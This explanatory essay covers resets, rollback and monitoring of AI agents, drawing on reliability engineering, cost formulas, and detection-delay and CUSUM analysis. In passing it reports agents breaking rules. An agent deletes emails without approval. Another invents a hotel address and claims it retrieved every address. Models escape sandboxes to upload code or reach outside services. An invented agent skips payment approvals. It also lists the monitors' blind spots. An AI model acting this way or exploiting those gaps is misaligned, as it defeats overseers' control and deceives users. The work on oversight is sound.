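# Scheduled and monitor-triggered resets of AI agents, and the limits of rollback

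## What a reset restores and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools may be a command line, a web browser or a payment service's interface. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs on two software benchmarks average several hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) each, more than many models can read at once.

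During a run, an agent can depart from its task or its rules. Any such departure is a deviation, even if nobody has noticed it. One remedy is to reset the agent, which means ending the current run's context and continuing with a fresh one. How much a reset repairs depends on where the effects of the deviation are.

The harness is the software around the model. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its cycle. The harness assembles a context from instructions, earlier actions and tool results, sends it to the model, turns the output into a tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next round. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so a run has continuity only because the harness stores text and data and supplies them again. Harnesses differ a good deal in how they do this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia,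 2026) cites a comparison in which coding harnesses around the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in tokens used per solved task.

### Four layers of state

The context is the text the model receives as input at a given step, including the record of its earlier steps. The workspace files are the code, spreadsheets and drafts in the directory where the agent works.

Another layer is memory, which *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes as structured notes that the agent writes to storage outside the context and reads back later, so that a second session can start from the findings of the first. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also includes in this layer the lists of open commitments, permissions and stored credentials that an agent carries across sessions, any of which can license its next action.

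The last layer is outside systems, such as a bank, a mailbox or someone else's database. A change there that the agent's checkpoints do not cover is an external effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent renamed a user account on a company chat server. Restoring the agent's own state would not undo that change.

Shah and Kathrotia use a single category, "environment," for everything the agent acts on. This section splits that category in two because a harness can copy and restore a directory but not a bank's ledger.

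### Five operations

A plain reset replaces the context and leaves the other layers unchanged. The new run usually needs information about the earlier work. In a post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic pairs the fresh context with a structured handoff, a file that records the state of the work and the next steps. Resetting this way takes extra tokens and time, and its value depends on whether the handoff contains enough for the next run to continue the work.

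A cold restart goes further, since the new run inherits only the task from the old one. The harness therefore has to return the workspace to its starting condition and prevent the new run from reading old notes.

Compaction shortens the context without ending the run. A model summarizes the history, and the summary replaces it. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all work this way, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and each later summary builds on the one before. After a bad summary, the agent can recover whatever it can read again from its files, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation. On one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth omitted about two.

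*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a loss affects behaviour. An agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for permission before acting. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. Restating the rule in the next message reduced this to 13, which suggests that losing the rule caused most of the unapproved deletions but not all of them. Compaction can therefore cause the kind of deviation that a reset is meant to correct.

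Rollback returns only part of the state to an earlier version, saved as a checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorted them by what the checkpoint covers. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves its own record of the conversation, the intermediate results and the pending steps. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project files and ties each checkpoint to a point in the task history. E2B, which provides isolated cloud machines, saves the file system and the memory of running programs. In every case, the checkpoint excludes outside systems. Anthropic's *Checkpointing*, the reference page for its coding agent Claude Code, lists further gaps, such as files changed only by shell commands.

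A reset may not fully restore even the context. The server running the model keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which leftovers from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request did not contain the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every failure.

Compensation is a new action that offsets an external effect nobody can erase, such as a refund for a payment or a correction after a mistaken email. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, records the old values of database rows before the agent changes them, and on rollback it writes those values back in reverse order. A refund is a weaker remedy because it restores the account balance but leaves both the payment and the refund in the books.

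| Operation | Context | Workspace files | Notes and memory | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Fresh, often with a handoff | Unchanged | Unchanged, and open to the new run | Unchanged |
| Cold restart | Fresh, with the task only | Back to the starting condition | Empty or out of reach | Unchanged |
| Compaction | A summary in place of the history | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
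| Rollback | Earlier version, if the checkpoint covers it | Earlier version, if the checkpoint covers them | Earlier version, if the checkpoint covers them | Unchanged |
| Compensation | Unchanged, apart from a record of the new action | Unchanged | Unchanged | A new action offsets the old one |

### Two triggers, and the hazard

A cap or a monitor can trigger a reset. A cap is a fixed limit on steps, tokens or time, after which the harness resets the agent whatever its condition. A monitor is a program or model that scores the run in progress and can raise an alarm. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses both in its coding experiments. Each run is limited to 100 steps, and a small language model reads the task and the agent's last eight steps and raises an alarm once enough of its scores point to failure. That monitor predicts whether the run will fail its tests,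 which is close to detecting a deviation but not identical, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule along the way.

Detection delay and false alarms describe how a trigger performs. Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, between the start of a deviation and when the agent stops. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have ended well if left alone.

How often deviations begin depends on the hazard, which is the probability that a deviation begins at the next step, given that none has begun so far. Even a small hazard makes a deviation likely over a long run. If the hazard is 0.5 per cent at every step, the chance of getting through 200 steps without a deviation is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent, so roughly 63 runs in 100 will deviate. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded average run lengths on its engineering tasks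 from about 50 events for one model to 337 for another, counting each model output and tool call as an event. A hazard of 0.5 per cent per event would give a 22 per cent chance of a deviation in a run of the shorter length and an 82 per cent chance in a run of the longer. These figures assume a constant hazard for simplicity. If the hazard rose as the context filled, a fresh context would be more useful.

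### An invented example: 200 steps of invoices

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company uses an agent to process supplier invoices over 200 steps. The instructions require a manager's approval before any payment order goes out. The agent keeps a spreadsheet of invoices in its workspace and a file of notes that it will read in later sessions.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
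| 50 | The harness saves a checkpoint |
| 60 | The agent begins to skip the approval |
| 75 | The agent writes "approval not needed" in its notes |
| 80 | The harness saves a second checkpoint |
| 90 | The agent sends three payment orders to the bank |
| 100 | A monitor raises an alarm |
| 150 | A cap would have ended the run |

The monitor's detection delay is 40 steps, and the cap's would have been 90. Both are too long to prevent the payments, because the run had to stop within 30 steps of the first skipped approval to keep the money in the account. The monitor's earlier stop is still useful because the cap would have allowed another 50 steps in which more orders could go out.

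Suppose the harness stops the agent at step 100 and returns it to the checkpoint from step 50, which covers the context and the workspace files, as in AgentRewind. The restored context ends before the first skipped approval, and the spreadsheet no longer contains the entries the agent made without approval. The agent must redo 50 steps of work, some of which were sound. The note from step 75 survives because this checkpoint doesn't cover notes. If the agent reads "approval not needed" there, it may skip approvals immediately, even though its context is otherwise clean. If the checkpoint also covers notes, the reset removes that line too.

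The bank has the three payment orders in either case, but the rollback removes the agent's record of them. The spreadsheet from step 50 lists those invoices as unpaid, and the restored context has no record of the orders, so the agent may well send all three again. Wu and colleagues call this effect replay. The rollback itself creates the danger, since an agent that had carried on from step 100 would have had the orders in its history.

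A return to step 80 leaves only 20 steps to redo, a saving of 30, but it repairs much less because it restarts the agent in the middle of its deviation. The restored context contains some twenty steps of skipped approvals, which the model will treat as normal procedure. The note already existed at step 80, so even a checkpoint that includes the notes restores it. The payment orders came after step 80, so the risk of paying twice is the same as before.

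A cold restart would clear the context, the spreadsheet and the notes, but it would also discard all 100 steps and still leave the orders at the bank. A full repair requires returning the agent to step 50, removing the note, and dealing with the orders at the bank. If the invoices were genuine, a manager could approve them after the fact instead of recalling the money, and the agent would need only a record that they are paid.

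### When to reset and what to reset

The example involves two decisions that the word "reset" tends to blur: when the run stops (the trigger) and what the next run starts from (the restoration). Either the alarm at step 100 or the cap at step 150 could lead to a compaction, a cold restart or a return to either checkpoint. Many coding harnesses already combine a fixed limit with a mild restoration by compacting the context when it reaches 90 to 95 per cent of the model's window, however well the run is going.

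*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) represents a rollback at step $t$ as a move from $(s_t, h_t, M)$ to $(s_r, h_r, M^+)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment, $h$ is the history in the context and $M$ is a memory stored outside the checkpoints. The environment and the history go back $k = t - r$ steps. The memory is not rolled back, and it gains lessons from the abandoned steps. In the invoice case, a return from step 100 to step 50 has $k = 50$, and a harness that kept the notes as they stood would carry "approval not needed" across in $M$. The formula has no term for the trigger. In the paper's system, a review can begin on a schedule or at the agent's request, and the same procedure then picks the checkpoint.

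Other designs divide the work in the same way but restore different things. Planarian gives the user, the harness and the agent the same rollback function, which restores files, running programs and supported databases. It keeps the context so that the agent still has the evidence of what failed, and adds a description of the restored state. AgentRewind also rolls back the context and inserts a short memory of the failed attempt. In Claude Code, a user can pick a point to return to and restore the files, the conversation or both. The most direct evidence that restoration matters independently of the alarms comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, which held the alarms fixed and changed only what the new run inherited. The share of solved tasks changed too.

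Separate choices can still constrain each other. A late trigger needs an old checkpoint, which may no longer exist. Hermes, one of the agents that Wu and colleagues examined, saves a copy before file changes and by default keeps at most 20 per project. Triggers also supply different information. When a cap ends a run, there is no sign that anything went wrong, let alone when. An alarm at step 100 shows only when the problem was detected. If it began at step 60, a person or another program still has to work that out before there is any reason to restore the checkpoint from step 50 rather than the one from step 80.

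## Scheduled resets and when a fixed limit helps

A cap on an agent's steps works like a rule to change a car's timing belt after a set distance, whether or not the belt looks worn. Engineers worked out long ago when such a rule saves money. Much of their theory also applies to agents, but its best-known result doesn't cover failures that nobody notices, which matter a great deal for agents.

### Age replacement

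Under age replacement, an engineer replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a fixed age, whichever comes first. *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (Barlow and Hunter, 1960) showed how to find the age that keeps a system running for the largest share of the time. It also covered a second policy, in which maintenance is due after a fixed total of operating hours, regardless of how many failures occur in between. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan's textbook *Mathematical Theory of Reliability* followed in 1965. A step cap corresponds to age replacement if the count restarts at zero with each new run.

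The version of the theory that minimises cost is the easiest to apply to agents. The average cost per step over many runs is

$$C(T) = \frac{c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)}{\int_0^T R(t)\,dt}$$

where $T$ is the cap. $R(T)$ is the probability that a run gets to step $T$ without failing, and $F(T) = 1 - R(T)$ is the probability that it fails before then. A planned reset costs $c_p$. A failure costs $c_f$, which includes the reset that follows it. The numerator is therefore the expected cost of one run, and the denominator is the run's expected length, because step $t$ adds to the length only if the run is still going at $t$. The formula assumes that every reset produces a run as good as new. A cold restart comes closer to this than a reset with a handoff.

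Suppose the time to failure follows a Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes, with shape 2 and scale 200 steps. Shape 2 means that the hazard rises in proportion to age, and $R(t) = e^{-(t/200)^2}$. Without a cap, a run lasts 177 steps on average. If a planned reset carries a penalty of 1 and a failure a penalty of 10, letting every run continue until it fails gives an average penalty of 0.056 per step. The best cap is about 67 steps, which reduces the average penalty to 0.030, although about 11 runs in 100 still fail before reaching the cap. Most of this reduction comes from the gap between the two penalties. If the penalty for a failure were only 2, the best cap would be about 218 steps and would reduce the average penalty by about 3 per cent.

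Now keep the mean life of 177 steps but make the hazard constant, at $\lambda = 1/177$ per step. The formula reduces to

$$C(T) = \lambda c_f + \frac{\lambda c_p}{e^{\lambda T} - 1}$$

The first term is the cost of running to failure. The second is the cost of the planned resets, which is positive for every finite cap. A 67-step cap raises the cost from 0.056 to 0.069 per step. The resets have no benefit because a run that has survived 67 steps is no more likely to fail at its next step than a new run. ReliaWiki's *Preventive Maintenance*, a page in an online reliability handbook, gives the two conditions under which age replacement is worthwhile: the failure rate increases with time, and a planned replacement costs much less than an unplanned one.

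If agents have a constant hazard, then, caps look like a waste. That conclusion holds only for failures that somebody notices at once.

### Deviations that nobody notices

An agent that starts skipping approvals keeps entering invoices, unlike a broken pump, which stops delivering water. The age-replacement formula does not account for the steps the agent takes before someone discovers the deviation.

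A small change to the model puts that charge in. Let deviations begin at a constant rate $\lambda$ per step, let each one cost $w$ per step until the next reset, and let a reset cost $c$. There is no monitor. In a run of $T$ steps, a deviation begins with probability of about $\lambda T$, on average about halfway through, so the run contains about $\lambda T \times T/2$ deviated steps. Dividing the costs by $T$ gives

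$$C(T) \approx \frac{c}{T} + \frac{w \lambda T}{2}, \qquad T^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{w\lambda}}$$

The first term falls as the cap gets longer and the second rises, so there is a best cap in between, even though the hazard never changes. The exact cost is

$$C(T) = \frac{1}{T}\left[c + w\left(T - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.002$, $w = 1$ and $c = 20$, the square-root rule gives a cap of 141 steps. The exact optimum is about 157 steps, with a loss of 0.27 per step. The rule gives a shorter cap because $\lambda T$ overstates the chance of a deviation during a long run, but the exact loss at 141 steps is less than 1 per cent above the minimum.

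| Cap in steps | Cost of resets per step | Damage per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 157 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| None | 0 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

These resets help only by ending each deviation sooner. They make deviations slightly more frequent, because a run that has already deviated can't deviate again until a reset corrects it. If the loss from each reset exceeds $w/\lambda$, which is 500 here, no cap is worthwhile.

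Maintenance engineers handle hidden failures in much the same way. NASA's guide to maintaining its buildings and their equipment (2008) describes a separate class of "failure-finding" tasks for detecting failures that give no sign, normally scheduled by time. Such a check can find a standby generator that would not start in a power cut. However, the engineer tests the generator and repairs it only if necessary, whereas a capped agent is reset without anyone checking whether it needs it.

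The result holds only if damage builds up step by step. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file does all its harm at once, and ending the run 50 steps later recovers nothing. The age-replacement formula is the right one for that kind of harm, and a cap then helps only if the hazard rises. The invoice agent does both kinds of harm. Each skipped approval adds a little damage, which an earlier reset would have limited, but the payment orders at step 90 went out all at once.

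### Parts and programs that age

Data can show whether the hazard rises, and airlines had such data decades ago. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap (1978) challenged the belief that more frequent overhauls make aircraft more reliable. In a passage that NASA quotes, they explain that for many items the likelihood of failure did not increase with operating age, so any age limit had little or no effect on how often they failed.

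NASA's guide cites a 1968 United Airlines study in which only 6 per cent of component types had a marked wear-out age, and another 5 per cent became gradually more likely to fail with age. The other 89 per cent had no wear-out period, including 68 per cent that failed most often when new. In a 1982 US Navy study, 20 per cent had a marked wear-out age, so the share varies with the equipment. Fixed intervals still suit parts that corrode, rub or suffer metal fatigue. For parts that fail mostly when new, a scheduled overhaul can do harm because it returns a stable machine to its riskiest period. A reset could do the same to an agent if the new run had to work out from a poor handoff what the previous run had done.

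Some programs age as they run. For example, memory that a program fails to release accumulates until the program slows down or crashes. In 1995 Huang and colleagues proposed software rejuvenation, a planned restart that clears out such build-up before it causes a failure, and AT&T used it in its telephone billing systems. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes the model behind the proposal. A program starts in a robust state and after a while enters one in which failure is possible. It then either fails and needs a long reboot, or undergoes a much shorter planned restart. Both return it to the robust state. The paper also reports a case of ageing at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, where a program that monitored hundreds of sensors used steadily more processor time and memory over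 fifteen days, although its workload stayed the same.

In their own calculation, the restart is itself a risk. During a restart, urgent tasks have to move to a backup computer and back, and the network may lose them on the way. Frequent restarts limit the program's aging but require more of these moves. The best interval depends on how fast the program ages and how reliable the moves are, not on how long the whole system has to run.

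For an agent, the handoff takes the place of the move. If the hazard is $at$ at step $t$ and each handoff succeeds with probability $\rho$, the cap that maximizes the chance of a failure-free run is $\sqrt{-2\ln\rho/a}$. With the Weibull hazard used earlier, $a$ is 0.00005. A 2 per cent chance of losing the task at each handoff then gives a cap of about 28 steps, and a 10 per cent chance gives about 65. Under a constant hazard, never resetting maximizes the chance of a failure-free run. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* extends the 1995 model to find the restart schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time, the same criterion as $C(T)$.

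### Whether agents wear out

There is some evidence that agents get worse as they run. The likely cause is their context, since a model's weights stay fixed during a run.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether an agent still obeys a safety rule after a long conversation about something else. GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". They wrote 103 tasks in six areas, including email, finance and file handling. In one task, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it, talks about the literature of Kyoto and about Bauhaus architecture, and then asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers compared short histories with long ones of about 6,000 tokens, and requests that repeated the rule with requests that did not. They ran every combination five times on each of seven models.

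When the user did not repeat the rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 1.0 per cent of runs after a short history and 12.4 per cent after a long one. The rate rose with the longer history for all seven models, and for the small Qwen3.5-4B it rose from 4.1 to 31.1 per cent. This is the best evidence here that the hazard grows with the context, but two lengths are too few to show the shape of the curve. The long histories were also far shorter than the several hundred thousand tokens of an average software run, and they consisted of chat, not the agent's own work. If most of the rise comes in the first few thousand tokens and the hazard then levels off, a cap of several hundred steps would do little.

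The same experiment suggests a simpler remedy than a reset, which is to repeat the rule. When the user did so after the long history, GPT-5.5 broke the rule in 1.0 per cent of runs, the same rate as after a short history. A reset would also have to repeat the rule. If the fresh context held only the request to resume the task, the agent would delete the file with no reason to back it up.

Shen and colleagues also prove a result about very long runs. Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance that an agent breaks a rule at its next opportunity given that it has kept it so far, is always at least some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. The probability of getting through $n$ opportunities safely is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so the agent is certain to break the rule eventually. The result requires a fixed minimum. If the hazard started at one half and halved each time, it would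 always be above zero, but the agent would have a 29 per cent chance of never breaking the rule. The researchers add that a violation may not be certain if the context is reset. Whether a cap has this effect depends on whether the reset lowers the hazard. If a fresh run has the same minimum hazard as an old one, a violation is still certain, and the cap can only cut short what follows it.

In an earlier study, *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested longer runs and looked for the cause. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's lasting goal was to keep down the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set value. This profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, each representing one quarter of trading, and ran to more than 90,000 tokens. Over the next ten steps, the researchers measured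 whether the agent returned to its original goal. They compared its purchases with those of the same model in an undisturbed run, and checked whether it sold the high-emission stocks it had bought.

All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old stocks in the hardest setting.

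To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply for almost every model. They then restored the user's messages and replaced each of the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence, and drift grew with the number of such replies. Agents seem to copy the behaviour in their own history, and wrong examples in that history seem to be more dangerous than its length. Most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, a step count is a poor guide to when an agent needs a reset. It would be better to reset when the task changes, because the record of the old phase then becomes a set of bad examples.

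*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives more reason to doubt that length alone is to blame. It had nine models each run a simulated vending machine business five times, for up to 2,000 messages each time. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Their context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it stopped growing once full. On average, every model stopped selling before the end of its runs, but this did not coincide with the context filling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full by day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its context was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167.

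That correlation rests on nine averages, each from a different model, so it can't show how any one model's hazard changes during a run. Length may still do some harm, since in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger context did worse than those with a smaller one. But the usual cause of a breakdown had little to do with age. An agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early, got an error, and was sidetracked by trying to solve a problem that would have resolved itself later that day. This can happen with any order, including the first. Four of the five runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days without selling anything, like the aircraft parts that fail when new.

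The benchmark gives stronger support to the other assumption behind a cap, that deviations persist. Backlund and Petersson report that agents rarely recovered once they had gone off course. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Old text was dropping out of its context throughout, but every new message repeated the mistake. A cap of 200 messages would have given that run at least six fresh starts, though nobody tested whether any would have worked. One run with Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover without a reset, giving up early on and starting to sell again after more than 800 messages.

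These two 2025 studies used models that are now well out of date, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents. To settle the matter, researchers would need to do what the airlines did: follow many runs of the same agent and record, at each step count, what share of the runs still on track deviate next. None of the three studies did this. Until someone does, silent deviations are a stronger reason for a cap than wear.

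### What a cap guarantees and what it costs

A cap's main strength is that it needs no detector. The harness counts steps and, as long as the agent can't alter the count, resets the agent at the limit however plausible its output looks. A persuasive explanation can't delay the reset, as it might with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Within one context, no deviation can last longer than the cap, and when deviations are rare, they last about half the cap on average.

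It also works with rough estimates of $\lambda$ and $w$, which nobody knows precisely for a real agent. In the example with the 157-step optimum, doubling or halving the cap raises the cost by only about a fifth. Because of the square root, overestimating the hazard by a factor of four makes the cap about half as long as it should be.

However, most of the resets are unnecessary. With the 157-step cap, about 73 in every 100 runs have not deviated when the reset comes. The harness must still perform a handoff each time, and the new run uses steps to work out where the task stands. A step count doesn't show whether a run has gone wrong or is making good progress on a long task. If every reset were a cold restart, an agent with a 67-step cap would never finish a job that takes 200 steps. But if the handoff describes the deviation as normal practice, the next run may continue it.

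A cap also resets the agent regardless of what it is about to do. In the invoice example, a cap of 67 steps would have reset the agent soon after the first skipped approval at step 60, before it wrote its misleading note or sent the payment orders at step 90. A stricter cap of 50 steps would have reset it at steps 50 and 100, and so would not have prevented the payments. Guaranteeing a reset within 30 steps of any deviation would require a cap of just under 30 steps. With a reset cost of 20 and the other figures used above, the cost of that cap is about 0.7 per step, more than two and a half times the minimum.

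## Resets triggered by a monitor and the delay before detection

Mechanics can measure a bearing's vibration and replace the bearing when the vibration grows, instead of replacing it after a fixed number of hours. Taheri, Kolmanovsky and Gusikhin (2019), in *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems*, place this condition-based approach between the older practices of replacing parts on schedule, whatever their health, and waiting for them to break. It avoids unnecessary replacements but works only for faults that give some warning. Similarly, when a monitor checks an agent's runs, the harness resets only those that seem to have deviated and lets the others continue.

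### The P-F interval

In the survey's simplified picture, a part performs normally in a stable zone, then enters a zone of degradation that ends in failure. Engineers mark the point where the degradation first becomes detectable as P (potential failure) and the point where the part stops doing its job as F (functional failure). The time between them is the P-F interval.

Suppose a bearing begins to vibrate noticeably eight weeks before it seizes, so its P-F interval is eight weeks. A mechanic who measures the vibration every two weeks will have at least six weeks to order and fit a new bearing, but one who measures it every ten weeks may find the bearing already seized. The mechanic can be sure of preventing the failure only if the time between checks plus the time needed to respond is shorter than the P-F interval.

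Condition-based maintenance works only if the fault produces a measurable sign early enough before the failure to leave time to act on it.

In the invoice example, P is step 60, when the agent first skips an approval. F depends on which harm the company wants to prevent. The interval is 30 steps for the payment orders but only 15 for the misleading note. A monitor that stopped the agent 20 steps after P would prevent the payments but leave "approval not needed" in the notes.

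### What a monitor can measure

Most agent monitors read the text of recent steps, usually with another language model. Others use the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the tokens it wrote, since low probabilities can indicate guesswork. A simple program can count repeated tool calls. On software tasks, a monitor can also run the tests. A company that controls the model can inspect its internal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that do this at every token the model produces.

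These signals reveal different faults, and most of them would miss the skipped approvals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Text of recent steps | Broken instructions, false statements | The missing approval, if the monitor has the rule and can see the whole invoice |
| Token probabilities | Guesswork and hesitation | Probably nothing, because the agent is sure that it needs no approval |
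| Repetition | Loops and repeated errors | Nothing useful, because every invoice needs the same few actions |
| Test results | Broken code, wrong totals | Nothing, because the totals are correct |
| Internal activity | Patterns like those in the classifier's training examples | Uncertain, because it depends on those examples |

A missing action is hard to find in text because every line that is present looks normal. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reads only the last eight steps, so it could not tell whether the agent asked for approval nine steps ago. OpenAI describes a similar limit in its work on long-running models, where checking actions one at a time is no longer enough to establish what the agent is trying to do over the whole run. For the invoices, the best monitor may be a short program that compares the approved invoices with the manager's own record. It would find the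 first skipped approval almost at once, but somebody would have to know in advance which rule to check.

An agent's account of its work can also hide a fault. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looked up the addresses of several hotels. When one lookup failed, the agent invented an address for that hotel and reported that it had retrieved them all. The report was fluent and confident, and only the tool's error message contradicted it. A monitor that reads the agent's prose without the tool results would have no evidence of the fault.

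### Whether the sign comes early enough

HINTBench also tests how much a monitor can detect before a run is over. Its main set has 536 artificial runs, none involving an attacker. A model planted mistakes in 400 of them and left the other 136 safe. Judging by its scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 350 of the 400 unsafe runs when it read them whole. When the researchers cut each unsafe run off just after its first risky action, the same model flagged only 161.

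Some of that drop occurred because Sonnet flagged shortened runs less readily. It flagged about 24 per cent of the safe runs when it read them whole, but only 6.5 per cent of the shortened safe ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the unsafe runs but raised more false alarms. The shortened unsafe runs also contained less to detect. A whole run often contains two or three planted mistakes and their consequences, while a shortened one contains a single mistake and nothing after it. Six specialised safety classifiers did worse still. With their standard prompts, they correctly classified about 50 to 58 per cent of the shortened runs, where guessing would score 50.

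Even a monitor that scores perfectly on the shortened runs could detect a failure too late, because each run already includes the first risky action. In one type of failure that Wang and colleagues describe, a user asks for a bank transfer and the agent submits it without confirming the account or the amount. The transfer itself is the first sign of failure, so the P-F interval is zero. Deleting the only copy of a file is similar. A monitor that reads completed steps can't prevent the harm in these cases.

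Other failures leave plenty of time to intervene. One OpenAI model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, before using it to upload code to GitHub. A monitor that treats attempts to get round a restriction as a warning sign would have had about an hour's notice. Nobody has measured how P-F intervals are distributed across agents' failures. In 95 failed runs that researchers examined, however, the mistakes began early and the symptoms appeared late. A late symptom moves P closer to F, so a monitor that waits for it has less time than the full interval between the mistake and the failure.

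### Time to act

Detection delay has five parts: waiting for evidence to appear, scoring it, waiting for the score to cross the alarm threshold, human review, and halting the agent.

Suppose the invoice monitor takes a reading every ten steps and raises an alarm after four suspicious readings. The agent skips the approval at step 60, just after a reading, so the first suspicious reading comes at step 70 and the fourth at step 100. Of the 40 steps of delay, 10 come from the gap between readings and 30 from the alarm threshold. Scoring takes less than a step, and the harness stops the agent without human review. If each step took 30 seconds and a manager needed 15 minutes to review the alarm, the agent would reach step 130 before being stopped. Pausing the agent during the review would avoid those extra steps, but would leave a sound run idle after every false alarm.

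Developers can shorten the scoring by first running checks that need little computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a sequence that starts with probes of internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, and finally automated investigation and a human response. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation used to run the monitored models. Spending longer on each score does not always improve detection. In HINTBench, GPT-5.5 scored 73.0 out of 100 for detection on whole runs with a low reasoning setting and 68.8 with a high one.

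Human review can take much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the most serious alerts were false alarms, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. These targets apply to OpenAI's own training and testing, where the agents work in sandboxes. The invoice agent takes 120 steps in an hour, four times the interval before the payments.

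*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident the following month in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from its sandbox. An alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. About nine-tenths of the total delay came after the acknowledgement, and instant detection would have saved only about 12 minutes.

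By November, halting had become much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts the limit at 35 seconds from a halt order to the end of a job's model output. Control Room, the system that halts jobs, tracks every job that uses a model in the company's research infrastructure. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the servers that run the model reject the job's next request. A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order because earlier authorisations are cached. If Control Room fails, the servers reject requests by default.

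For the invoice agent, 35 seconds is about one step. But the control acts on requests for model output, so it can't recall a command that the agent has already issued.

### The CUSUM rule

A monitor's individual readings are usually too noisy to justify a reset, so the monitor has to combine several. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician Ewan Page proposed for factory inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954).

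1. Take the monitor's reading $x_t$ at step $t$ and compute its log-likelihood ratio, $\ell_t = \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$. Here $f_1$ is the probability of that reading in a run that has deviated, and $f_0$ is its probability in a sound run. The ratio is positive if the reading is more typical of a deviation.
2. Add it to a running sum, and set the sum to zero if it would fall below zero: $S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$, with $S_0 = 0$.
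3. Raise an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose a monitor marks 10 per cent of sound steps and 50 per cent of deviated steps as suspicious, and the rest as clear. A suspicious mark then adds $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$ to the sum, and a clear one subtracts 0.59. With a threshold of 6.9, five suspicious marks in a row raise an alarm. Six suspicious marks and four clear ones in ten steps also raise an alarm if the last mark is suspicious, because they add up to 7.3.

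The floor at zero prevents earlier good behaviour from offsetting later deviations. Without it, the 59 sound steps before the first skipped approval would take the sum to about −22 on average, and it would then take more than 40 deviated steps to bring the sum back to zero.

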